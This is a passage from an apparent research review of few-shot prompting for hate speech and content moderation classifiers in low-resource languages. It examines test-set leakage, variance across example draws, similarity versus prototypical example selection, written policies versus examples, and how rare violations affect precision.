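As printed, the algorithm picks its ten examples from the same batch of 100 comments that it then scores. This leakage from the example pool means that, for ten comments in every hundred, the prompt would already contain the comment and its correct label.

Copying the labels of the ten test comments that also appear in the prompt explains at most 3 of the 19 percentage points GPT-3.5 gained in accuracy. If it copied all ten and stayed at its earlier 72.3% on the other 90 comments, its accuracy would be (10 + 0.723 × 90) ÷ 100, or about 75%. To reach the reported 91%, it must also have labelled 81 of the other 90 correctly. Copying explains about 0.02 of the 0.19 gain in F1. The prompt gives the answers for five of the 18 toxic comments, but GPT-3.5 already caught nearly all the toxic comments without them.

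An indirect effect is harder to rule out. If the batches follow the order the comments were stored in, the examples may come from the same threads as the comments being scored and contain the same insults. A moderator will rarely have ten labelled comments from the same thread. But the pseudocode may not match the program. Read literally, it never removes a comment from the prompt after classifying it, so the last comment in a batch would follow 99 others. If the program set the ten examples aside before scoring, there was no direct leakage.

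*Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu* (Zubair, 2025), a master's thesis that went online in August 2026, reports the same experiment. The algorithm and scores are identical, so the thesis does not independently confirm the result. It also shows that the November 2026 figures date from July 2025 or earlier.

The thesis reports that the program drew new random examples for each batch. The average therefore covers 728 draws, so one lucky set of examples can't explain it. But the test used 7,280 labelled comments as examples, whereas a team with only ten has to rely on a single draw. Neither document reports how much scores varied between draws. The highest batch score doesn't show this either, because the zero-shot run, which used no examples, also had a best batch 0.16 above its average.

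### Fine-tuning on the same comments

In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 60% of these comments, or nearly 44,000. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B both reached an F1 of 0.94. Multilingual BERT reached 0.82, slightly below GPT-3.5 with ten examples. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is approximate because the fine-tuned models were tested on a fifth of the comments and GPT-3.5 on all of them.

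That paper's zero-shot scores, including the 0.56 for Mistral, deserve little weight. It gives no prompt for them and explains only that the program chose the class with the highest predicted probability. The models may have used an untrained classification layer. Multilingual BERT scored 0.15, which is what a model would get by labeling every comment toxic. The thesis also lists an accuracy of 22% for Gemma 2B, which is impossible. Of the 4,964 comments, 4,190 were non-toxic and the model labeled 4,797 non-toxic, so its accuracy must have been at least 81%.

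### Four hand-picked examples in Urdu

A second study, *Prompt-driven Detection of Offensive Urdu Language using Large Language Models* (Maab, Haider and Yamagishi, 2026), tested stronger models with fewer examples on two datasets in Roman Urdu and one in Urdu script. Each prompt contained two abusive and two harmless posts from the dataset being tested. The researchers chose these posts by hand because random draws can produce ambiguous or untypical examples, and they made sure to include common abusive terms. The two classes are about the same size in all three datasets, so accuracy is a fair measure.

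| Model | Roman Urdu tweets: 0 examples | 4 | Roman Urdu YouTube comments: 0 | 4 | Urdu script: 0 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.1 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.2 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 50.8 | 69.1 |

As in AfriHate, the strongest model gained the least. The largest gain, 18 points, was for a model that had previously done no better than guessing. In a test on the tweets, the Llama 3 models did not clearly improve when given six examples instead of four.

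Four posts out of about 10,000 can add at most 0.04 points through direct leakage. The team also used these datasets to choose the prompt wording, label names and number of examples, which is a milder form of leakage. They tried only one set of examples and didn't compare it with a random set, so the results can't show whether choosing by hand was worth the effort.

In a harder version of the task, with five classes and one example of each, the examples raised Llama 3 8B's score from 21.3% to 48.6% when the instructions were in Roman Urdu. With English instructions, the same examples lowered it from 59.1% to 58.2%. The model had often refused to answer the Roman Urdu prompt, and stricter instructions only partly solved this. The examples probably helped mainly by getting the model to give a label at all, rather than by teaching it the rule.

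When writing the prompt in Roman Urdu, Maab and colleagues found no single term for "not abusive" that worked in every context, so they used words for "ethical" and "unethical". With four examples, GPT-4's accuracy on the tweets was 92.9% with English instructions, 90.1% with Urdu and about 86% with Roman Urdu. Both the language and the labels changed, so either could explain the differences in accuracy.

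### Llama 2 on Bengali and Hindi

Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 500 posts per language. They first machine-translated the posts into English and fine-tuned the model on 500 posts from four languages combined. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how well Llama 2 classifies Bengali or Hindi text, but it does compare several kinds of examples. The scores are F1, with each class weighted by its size.

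| What the prompt contained | Bengali | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 33.9 | 34.6 |
| 4 examples | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| 8 examples | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| 16 examples | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Posts the model had got wrong, with explanations | 59.1 | 61.5 |
| A written rule and a few explained examples | 59.1 | 85.7 |
| The same with more examples | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| A written rule and explained mistakes | 86.8 | 83.5 |

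On a balanced test set, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 33. The Bengali data is nearly balanced, so the first three prompts were almost useless on it. Prome and colleagues report that the model leaned strongly towards answering "hate speech". In a separate test, swapping the order of the definitions of hateful and harmless speech raised the score by about 4 points in both languages.

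The scoring may explain part of the lean. The model often refused to classify a post, and the program took the first keyword in each reply as the answer. A refusal that mentioned hate speech could therefore have been counted as a "hate speech" label.

The model's tendency to label posts hateful may also explain why including its mistakes in the prompt helped so much. If it called nearly everything hateful, nearly all its mistakes were harmless posts. A prompt full of these posts, now correctly labelled, would push it towards answering "harmless" whatever the posts said, through the label bias described earlier. The corrected posts also came with explanations, which the ordinary examples lacked. A fair control would use the same number of other harmless posts, also with explanations.

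When the prompt already had a written rule and several explained examples, switching the examples to mistakes raised the score by 1.4 points in Bengali and lowered it by 2.0 in Hindi. With 500 posts and a score near 86, chance alone moves a result by about 1.5 points either way, so the evidence that mistakes make better examples is weak in both languages. The paper also doesn't specify whether the mistakes came from the 500 scored posts.

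The ordinary examples may have done badly because of their labels. The paper's sample four-example prompt labels "Alim is a pervert" as not hate speech, while its prompt with the written rule labels "Mahi is a pervert" as hate speech, though only the name differs. A model shown the first example learns the wrong answer for the second, and adding more examples chosen this carelessly wouldn't help much.

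The Hindi test set comes from HateCheckHIn, a functional test, and simple neural networks trained on part of it scored up to 98 on the rest. Functional tests usually contain many sentences built from the same templates. A random split can put sentences from the same template in both the training and test data, which makes the task look easier than it is.

### Examples written for the test

One way to avoid leakage is to write the examples from scratch. In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote four offensive and four harmless examples for Danish, rather than taking them from the 3,289 Facebook and Reddit posts in their dataset. They used the same eight in every few-shot prompt. Models that they had also fine-tuned reached similar best scores with and without the examples, but the gains were less consistent when the examples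 were included.

Examples invented for a prompt may not sound like real posts. Invented Danish insults are much closer to real posts than the news sentences that Min and colleagues tried, but a model may still learn less from invented insults than from real ones.

The Danish study also reports how often models gave unusable answers, which is unusual. Without examples, Gemma 2 9B failed to give a readable yes or no to the plain question 41% of the time, compared with 2% for Mistral 7B. The program counted these failures as "not offensive", so without the failure rates a reader would mistake them for errors of judgment. The smaller of the two balanced test sets had only 85 posts, so chance could easily move a score by 4 points.

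### Keeping the pool separate

*LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of leakage in software tests, describes overlap between test items and a model's original training data as hard to detect, because outsiders can't see that data. It contrasts this with overlap between test items and the prompt examples, which is easy to check because the researchers have both lists.

Scores become more inflated as more of the test set leaks into the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) fine-tuned models that look for security flaws in code, adding between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data. F1 rose almost in a straight line with the share added.

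The share of test answers that appear in the prompt depends on how the examples are selected. Ten examples drawn at random from a batch of 100 test posts include 10% of the answers. If similarity selection searches a pool that contains the test posts, the closest match to each post is the post itself, so every answer appears in a prompt. A leak that adds 3 points under random selection could therefore produce a nearly perfect score under similarity selection. Comparing the two methods requires a pool with no test posts.

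People repost the same insult with small changes, so removing exact copies isn't enough. In Roman Urdu or Latin-letter Hindi, two copies may differ only in spelling, and a search for identical text will miss them. Researchers can instead keep all posts from the same thread or author on one side of the split, then read the most similar remaining pairs.

### How many draws a test needs

The Urdu and Danish tests each used one fixed set of examples, so each result applies only to the set used. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) gives an idea of how much another set might change the results. With ten random examples, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on three English classification tasks had a spread of about 5 to 8 points across draws. When the examples were chosen by similarity, the spread was under 2 points.

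Results from larger models tend to vary less. In one set of results in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), the spread with correctly labelled examples was 10.1 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 0.5 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The closest figures for moderation in low-resource languages come from *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026), which trained a small network on voice recordings instead of prompting a model. Over five draws, macro-F1 varied by about one point, and the variation was no smaller with 50 examples than with one.

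These spreads determine how small a difference a test can detect. If scores vary between draws with standard deviation *s*, and each of two selection methods gets *n* independent draws, the difference between their averages has a standard error of *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*). A difference needs to be about twice that to be distinguishable from chance. With *s* = 6, ten draws per method can detect a difference of 5.4 points, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 70 draws per method. With *s* = 1, ten draws per method can detect a difference of 0.9 points.

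*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) is an example of careful design, although it studies images. The researchers kept the test images out of the example pool and drew ten sets of examples for each task and set size. They balanced the labels where possible, used each set for every test image, and reported the average and standard deviation. The same design with 1,000 moderation posts would take 10,000 model calls for each selection method, compared with the about 145,000 calls Zubair and colleagues made.

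## Direct comparisons of selection methods in moderation

Several moderation studies keep the model and the number of examples fixed and change only how the examples are chosen, but their results conflict. On Bluesky posts, showing a model the labelled posts most similar to the new one made it flag far more harmless posts than random examples did. In tests on hate speech and illegal advertising, similar examples improved the results. The conflict may be due to which harmless posts the search for similar examples could find. None of the studies reports separate results for a low-resource language, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to one.

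### Three ways of choosing examples for Bluesky posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModerationBench, a benchmark of 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. The posts, many of which include images, are divided into four groups of 1,000.

| Group | Where the posts came from | Violations, according to the annotators |
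| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Everything posted from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

Two of the researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions of nine kinds of violation, including pornography, threats and rudeness. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A third researcher settled most of the disagreements.

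Ten models that read both text and images then judged the posts, with examples in the prompt. The 100 examples were ten posts for each of nine kinds of violation and ten safe posts. The violations came from posts that Bluesky had labelled, and the safe posts from a pool of 844,000 posts by organisations. No test post appeared among the examples.

Majumdar and colleagues compared random selection with two methods based on embeddings. Prototypical selection averages the embeddings of all posts with a given label and takes the ten posts closest to that average, so every new post gets the same examples. For each new post, similarity selection takes the ten closest posts with each label and the ten closest safe posts.

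| | Prototypical | Random | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless posts in the random group that models flagged (average of ten models) | 13.6% | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged as "rude" (all models together) | 523 | 700 | 1,247 |

Most models scored best with prototypical examples, but their lead over random examples is uncertain because random selection was tested with only one draw. Similarity selection made a much larger difference, raising the share of random posts that Gemma 3 flagged from 28.1% with prototypical examples to 55.1%, and the share that Llama 4 flagged from 23.1% to 49.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged less than 6% with all three methods, so a strong model may be much less sensitive to the choice of method.

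### Examples against the written policy

The same study tested giving the model the written policy as an alternative to examples. The version used for Bluesky is about 3,000 words long and contains short label definitions, general guidelines and detailed rules. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers wrote most of the detailed rules from the documentation of the image classifier that Bluesky uses. The prompts with examples included only the short definitions.

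On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with prototypical examples. These scores cover violations alone, so they aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores in earlier sections. The published percentages are consistent with a test on 988 random posts with 24 violations, slightly fewer than the benchmark's description implies. With those totals, the scores can be converted back into post counts.

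| | Violations caught (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5, policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, prototypical examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, prototypical examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, prototypical examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

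Gemini's two scores differ because it classified one harmless post differently. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 each caught six or seven more violations with examples than with the policy, but also raised about 25 more false alarms. These differences are imprecise because the sample has only 24 violations, so each one changes recall by about four points.

Other open models did clearly worse with examples. Qwen3.5 flagged about 3% of the random posts when given the policy and 21.8% when given prototypical examples. Part of that gap may come from the number of requests per post. The policy needed only one request, but a hundred example posts with images did not fit into the open models' prompts, so the researchers sent separate requests for sexual, graphic and hostile content and counted the post as a violation if any of the three flagged it. If each request wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, and the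 errors are independent, the three together wrongly flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The paper describes this split only for the open models, so the results for Gemini and GPT-5.6 are a cleaner comparison of policy and examples.

When the policy led to a more lenient decision than the examples did, that decision was usually correct. Gemma 4 called 27 of the moderated posts safe with the policy but flagged them with examples, and the annotators had judged 22 of them safe. Many contained mild swearing or political argument. The policy explicitly allows crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group. Detailed rules of this kind roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged, compared with the short definitions alone.

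The policy was also cheaper. These are the costs of labelling the whole benchmark with the two commercial models, and the time that Gemma 4 needed for each post:

| | Policy | Prototypical | Random | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | $41 | $113 | $158 | $494 |
| GPT-5.6 | $63 | $2,001 | $819 | $2,553 |
| Gemma 4, seconds per post | 0.95 | about 6 | – | 14.7 |

Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with prototypical examples than with the policy, and about 16 times slower with similarity selection. Similarity selection is the slowest method because it doesn't benefit from caching. Much of the extra time comes from the images in the examples, so a text-only system would slow down far less.

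Examples of pornography or self-harm can also trigger a provider's safety filter. Google's filter blocked 11.4% of requests about moderated posts when Gemini received examples, compared with at most about 0.7% when it received written instructions. A team that uses real abusive content as examples could have the same problem in any language.

### Why similar examples caused over-flagging

Majumdar and colleagues suggest that similar examples led the models to match superficial words and images. A more specific explanation is that the prompts lacked harmless posts resembling the post being classified. This explanation is an interpretation of their design, and they did not test it.

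Suppose the new post is "This damn printer ate my essay again." A search among posts labelled "rude" returns posts in which people swear at each other, while a search among the safe posts returns, for example, a university library's notice about its printers. Every post in the prompt that contains swearing is then a violation. On the Bayesian account described earlier, these examples can't distinguish the rule "flag all swearing" from the rule "flag swearing at people". A harmless post with swearing would do so, but the accounts of news outlets and universities contain very few. The problem is milder with prototypical examples, because a typical insult has less in common with a complaint about a printer.

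The pattern of errors fits this explanation. "Rude" accounted for 43% of all false alarms across the three methods, and similarity selection produced more than twice as many as prototypical selection.

Llama 4 flagged 30.9% of the safe test posts under similarity selection, but only 2% with the written policy. At least for this model, a lack of similar harmless examples cannot fully explain the result, because the safe test posts and safe examples all come from organisations, so similarity selection could find close matches. The 90 violations in each prompt may have outweighed the 10 safe examples, however well those matched. The imbalance was the same for all three selection methods, but a model may give the violations more weight when they resemble the new post.

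Incorrect labels are another possible cause. The annotators judged about one in six of the moderated posts to be harmless, and the example violations came from the same source. A search for examples similar to a harmless post is likely to find more of these doubtful cases than a random draw would, because they are the "violations" that most resemble harmless posts. The prompt would then contain mislabeled examples that closely resemble the new post. Posts near the average of their class probably have more reliable labels.

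Researchers could test the first explanation by replacing the organisations' posts with ordinary ones. More than 97% of the random posts were harmless, so people could check a few thousand with modest effort. If similarity selection then stopped over-flagging, the missing harmless posts were the main cause. Otherwise, the labels or the imbalance would be a more likely cause.

### The same posts with a mixed pool

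*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of selection methods. System One models read text as a language model does, but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. Mazzoni and Failla replaced the images in ModerationBench with written descriptions and kept 3,689 posts, 30% of them violations. For each post, they retrieved the five most similar other posts from the whole set, regardless of whether those posts were violations.

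With one of the two models, Jev, F1 rose from 73.2 without examples to 79.1 with them, and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. Retrieval helped on mostly the same posts once the search could return harmless posts of every kind. But this test differs from the earlier one in several other ways, including the type of model and the number of examples, and it did not compare retrieval with random selection.

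The benchmark's composition also makes the search look more useful than it would be on a real platform. About a quarter of the posts come from organisations, and all of those are safe. Their nearest neighbours are probably other organisations' posts, so the prompt would contain five "safe" labels, which almost reveal the answer. Predicting each post's label by a vote among its neighbours' labels, like the control in the film-review experiment described earlier, would show how much of the gain comes from this.

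For the second model, Laya, retrieval raised F1 on HateXplain, a set of offensive and normal posts, from 57.3 to 59.3 but lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 43.3%. Laya's ability to rank offensive posts above normal ones fell almost to chance. Retrieval mostly made Laya flag more posts, which can raise F1 when violations are common, even if accuracy falls.

### Tests in which similar examples did better than random ones

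The clearest gain over random selection comes from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*. It tested three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on the English HateCheck, a functional test with 3,728 short sentences, 69% of them hateful. Each few-shot prompt contained four hateful and four harmless examples in alternating order. The "diverse" method groups each class into four clusters and takes the sentence nearest the centre of each, which makes it a close relative of prototypical selection. These are macro-F1 scores for prompts without a definition of hate speech:

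| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 75.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| Random | 77.8 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Diverse | 80.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Similarity | 87.7 | 91.2 | 94.3 |

Across all prompts, similarity selection beat random selection by 5.6 to 11.7 points. It also reduced over-flagging. The best combination wrongly flagged 7.9% of the harmless sentences, compared with an average of 32.4% over all 36 combinations in the thesis.

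HateCheck provides similarity selection with closely matched hateful and harmless examples, which it lacked on Bluesky. Many of the harmless sentences in HateCheck were written to resemble hateful ones, and Bateni searched each class separately. For a sentence declaring hatred of women, the search returns a hateful sentence with almost the same wording and a harmless one in which the speaker denies hating women. Together, these examples show the model where the boundary between hateful and harmless sentences is.

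The pool of examples was the test set minus the sentence being classified. Because HateCheck's sentences come from templates, the nearest example is often a near-copy of the test sentence. A pool used in practice would rarely contain such close matches, so the gains on real posts are likely to be smaller. The random baseline is also a single draw, though the ten-point gap is larger than most of the spreads between draws reported earlier.

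Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, avoided the leakage by drawing their examples from a separate training set. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on English posts that express hate indirectly, often without any slur. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the test posts were hateful. With eight examples in total, the results were:

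| | Macro-F1 | Harmless posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 70.5 | 32.1% |
| BM25 (word overlap) | 73.8 | 25.6% |
| Selective retrieval | 76.8 | 22.6% |

Selective retrieval has three steps:

1. The model guesses which group the new post is about.
2. The search takes labelled posts about that group, then posts about similar groups, and fills any remaining places by word overlap.
3. If these examples share few words with the new post, and the model's explanation relies only on a quoted phrase of one to three words, the method replaces them with the examples that BM25 ranks highest.

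The second step is meant to show the model, using hateful and harmless posts about the same group, that naming the group does not determine the label. By itself, this step did no better than plain word overlap. The last three points came from the replacement rule in step 3, and they disappeared when Kim and Lee removed either of its two conditions. The rule also depends on a threshold that they tuned on labelled posts. The 3.3 points from plain word overlap are therefore the safer estimate of what retrieval adds. Embedding similarity scored 72.3, slightly below word overlap.

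The third comparison concerns advertising for drugs, gambling, fake documents and similar goods. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) drew examples from 4,480 tweets and search results, half of them illicit. With Mistral 7B, both BM25 and embedding similarity beat random selection at almost every number of examples. The gap was widest with eight examples or fewer and narrowed at about 32 or more, as in the long-prompt experiments described earlier, but it remained wide when the model had to name one of 13 categories.

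Example order also mattered more in small prompts. Across shuffled orderings of eight examples, F1 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 0.6 points for 64 examples.

Wu and colleagues also report that prompting matched fine-tuning with 22 times fewer labelled texts, because 200 examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on all 4,480. That figure is misleading if, as the paper's description suggests, the search chose a new 200 from the full set for each text. In that case both methods used 4,480 labels, and selecting examples by similarity shortened the prompt without reducing the labelling.

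In another of their experiments, Mistral classified 84% of harmless texts correctly with 64 random examples, but 78% when the examples apparently included no harmless texts. The paper doesn't explain this second condition in detail, but the drop is consistent with missing harmless posts being the explanation for the Bluesky puzzle.

### Retrieval in English, French and Arabic

*RAG and Recall* (Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) presents HS-RAG as a method for languages with limited resources. The system searches 1,093 Wikipedia documents and 54,000 posts from hate speech datasets, with the posts split equally between English, French and Arabic. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, then labels the new post with the retrieved text in its prompt. Compared with a "zero-shot" baseline, the system raised F1, weighted by class size, from 0.60 to 0.76 in French and from 0.45 to 0.89 in Arabic.

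These gains are almost no evidence of retrieval's effect. The baseline was Llama with no prompt and an untrained classification layer added, so its answers were close to arbitrary. Some of the baseline's accuracies, such as 58.15%, are also impossible with the 1,000 test posts per language that the paper describes, so the two systems may not have had the same test set. There was also no comparison with random examples.

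The Arabic score is also less impressive than it looks, because only about 4% of the Arabic test posts seem to have been hateful, and a system that flagged nothing would have a weighted F1 of about 0.94. For the hateful class alone, HS-RAG's F1 was 0.18, and a version that reuses stored answers for similar posts reached 0.23. The fine-tuned model found none of the hateful posts.

### Rules and examples together

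The Bluesky study compared a full policy and examples separately, while Mazzoni and Failla combined them. Their tasks required the model to name the rule a comment broke or answer that it broke none. In six large Reddit communities, where half of the comments were violations, Jev got 52.7% of them exactly right with the written rules. Adding five similar past decisions raised this to 65.1%. On HateModerate, which covers 41 points of Facebook's hate speech policy, the same addition raised accuracy from 29.4% to 51.6%.

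Adding the rules to the examples had no such effect. When the model already had the five past decisions and a short list of possible answers, the full text of the rules changed its accuracy from 72.5% to 71.1% on the Reddit comments and from 50.9% to 50.8% on HateModerate. The examples seem to have contained most of what Jev could use. When the researchers replaced the names of the Facebook rules with arbitrary codes in one version, accuracy was slightly higher. The model must have learned from the pairing of posts with labels in the examples.

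Bateni's results support the same conclusion. Adding a definition of hate speech to a prompt without examples raised Gemma 2's macro-F1 by 7.5 points, but adding it to prompts with examples either changed the scores little or lowered them by up to 4.2 points.

These findings are compatible with the written policy's strong results on Bluesky. HateCheck's definition is a general description of hate speech, and models have usually learned something similar in training. Bluesky's detailed rules list exceptions, such as crude language that attacks nobody, that a model would not have learned in training. Written exceptions and harmless lookalikes both show where the rule stops applying. A team with few labelled posts can write the exceptions down first and save its examples for cases that are hard to describe.

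### How rare violations change the comparison

The groups in ModerationBench show how much precision depends on the share of violations. These are Gemma 4's results with the same prototypical examples throughout. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Group | Share of violations | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderated | 84% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | about 85% |
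| Near-moderated | 35% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.82 | about 22% |
| Random | 2.4% | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 | about 5% |

Gemma 4 had its highest F1 on the moderated posts, but it flagged nearly all of them, including most of the harmless ones, and flagging every post would have given the same F1. It was most selective on the random posts, where its F1 was lowest. It flagged 7.1% of them with a precision of 0.31, so of every 1,000 random posts it flagged 71, and about 22 of those were violations. The other 49 would each need a human check or be removed by mistake.

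Rarity also changes how much the selection method matters. Suppose a model catches every violation and wrongly flags harmless posts at the average rates from the Bluesky test:

| | False-alarm rate | Precision if half the posts are violations | Precision if 2.4% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypical | 13.6% | 88% | 15% |
| Random | 17.2% | 85% | 12% |
| Similarity | 28.7% | 78% | 8% |

On a balanced test, precision is 10 points lower with similarity selection than with prototypical selection, and a small gain in recall could hide the loss. On an ordinary stream of posts, precision is half as high with similarity selection, and moderators have twice as many false alarms to review. The studies that favour retrieval mostly used test sets in which 39% to 69% of the texts were violations. They would be more useful to moderators if they also reported the false-alarm rate on a random sample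 of posts.

Wu and colleagues tested their system, using similarity selection with 32 examples, on both balanced and unfiltered data. On the balanced test, 91% of the texts it flagged were illicit. On 100,000 unfiltered tweets, of which they checked a random sample by hand, precision was 69%, with about the same recall. If the false-alarm rate was still the 8.3% of the balanced test, about 16% of those tweets must have been illicit. At the 2.4% prevalence found on Bluesky, only about one in five of the system's flags would be correct.

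### How far the results apply to low-resource languages

The table brings together the pools, languages and gains. For HS-RAG and Jev, the studies had no random selection to compare with.

| Test | Pool | Violations | Language | Retrieval compared with random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModerationBench | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, and 844,000 posts by organisations | 90 of the 100 examples | No breakdown | False alarms up from 17.2% to 28.7% |
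| HateCheck | The other sentences in the test set | 69% of the pool | English | Macro-F1 up 5.6 to 11.7 points |
| Implicit hate | Separate training set | About 39% of the test posts | English | Macro-F1 up 3.3 points with word overlap, 6.3 with selective retrieval |
| Illicit promotion | 4,480 tweets and search results | 50% of the pool | Mostly Chinese and English | Better, most clearly with eight examples or fewer |
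| HS-RAG | 54,000 posts and 1,093 Wikipedia documents | About 4% of the Arabic test posts | English, French, Arabic | Not tested |
| Jev on Bluesky posts | The other posts in the benchmark | 30% of the pool | No breakdown | Not tested (F1 up 5.9 points over no examples) |

Arabic comes closest to a low-resource language, but it is among the 20 best-resourced languages in the index by Massoud and Ahmadi, and HS-RAG could search 18,000 labelled Arabic posts. The illicit promotion data includes some Thai and other languages, but there are no separate scores for them.

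The arithmetic of rare violations is the same in any language. Harmless lookalikes are probably useful in any language too, because if every example with a certain word is a violation, the prompt doesn't show whether the word alone makes a post a violation. The retrieval gains are less likely to carry over at the same size, because they depend on an encoder that may be as weak as the one tested on Hausa, or on word overlap, which variable spelling makes less reliable.

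Small pools are another obstacle. If 12% of a team's 300 labelled posts are hateful, the search has only 36 hateful posts to choose from. Harmless lookalikes are easier to find, because the team can search unlabelled posts for the words that appear in its hateful examples and ask a native speaker to pick out the harmless ones. The team can also search by target group, as Kim and Lee did, if the model recognises local names for groups or the team has a list of them, such as HateLexicon, which the next section covers.

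Prototypical selection gives a fixed set that a native speaker can check. But it also depends on an encoder, and ten posts close to the same average may be nearly identical. They would show the model typical insults, which it may already recognise, and leave out the covert abuse that existing systems missed in Swahili. Choosing one post per cluster, as Bateni did, would give more variety, though it gained at most 3 points over random examples in English.

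## Local knowledge and the choice of posts to label

All the selection methods so far start from a pool of labelled posts. A team working in a new language has to create that pool, and if it can afford only a few hundred labels, it must choose which posts to label. Random sampling from a live platform works poorly. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, a random sample of 300 tweets would contain about one hateful tweet on average, and 42% of such samples would contain none.

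### What the first few hundred labels buy

The 2022 experiments of Röttger and colleagues are still a useful guide to the value of each extra label. They fitted a simple curve to the scores of their encoders:

macro-F1 = *a* + *b* × ln(number of labelled posts)

On this curve, each doubling of the data was worth about 5.5 points in Spanish and, judging by the scores at 20 and 2,000 posts, about 2 points in Hindi. (The published table gives 4.2 for Hindi, but some of its rows seem to be in the wrong order.)

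If every label costs the same, going from 1,000 labeled posts to 2,000 costs ten times as much as going from 100 to 200, for the same gain. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers about 8 cents per label for German TikTok comments. At that price, going from 100 to 200 costs about $8, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 costs about $83. Labels for African languages would probably cost more, because the usual crowdwork platforms have no annotators for them. Röttger and colleagues advise teams to label a small set first and measure the gain before paying for more.

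Extra labels can even do harm if they all come from the same search. In one experiment, a multilingual encoder learned first from 20,000 English posts and then from Hindi or Arabic ones. Its macro-F1 on Multilingual HateCheck fell as the number of Hindi or Arabic posts grew:

| Labelled posts in the language | Hindi | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

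Over the same range, its score on held-out tweets from the training dataset rose from 0.52 to 0.60 in Hindi and from 0.52 to 0.70 in Arabic. Both datasets came from a narrow set of hashtags or keywords, and the encoder increasingly labelled everything else harmless. Prompting can't cause this damage because it doesn't change the model's weights. But a pool of examples from one narrow search will still have none that are useful for most other kinds of hate. Röttger and colleagues recommend collecting posts from several platforms, many users and a wide range of keywords.

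They chose posts at random but expected active learning to need fewer. In active learning, a classifier trained on a few labels picks the posts likely to improve it most, often those it classifies with the least confidence. Annotators label those posts, and the cycle repeats. Hakimi and colleagues tested this on comments about immigration, starting with 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. None of their four ways of picking comments reliably beat random choice.

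This may be because a language model had already reduced 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and the team had then raised the share of probable violations in the sample. Once a filter has found the relevant posts, choosing among them at random may be good enough.

In the same study, GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, and encoders trained on its labels did better than encoders trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The comments were in German, and a model that reads Somali less well will make more mistakes. Prompting has a further problem, because examples that a model labels for its own prompt can only reflect how it already interprets the rule.

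### HateLexicon: asking local people for the words

Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, started from vocabulary instead. They paid people in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to list slurs, names of targeted groups, and neutral words that often appear in hateful posts. Contributors could look for terms wherever they liked, and others from the same country checked the entries. The result is HateLexicon:

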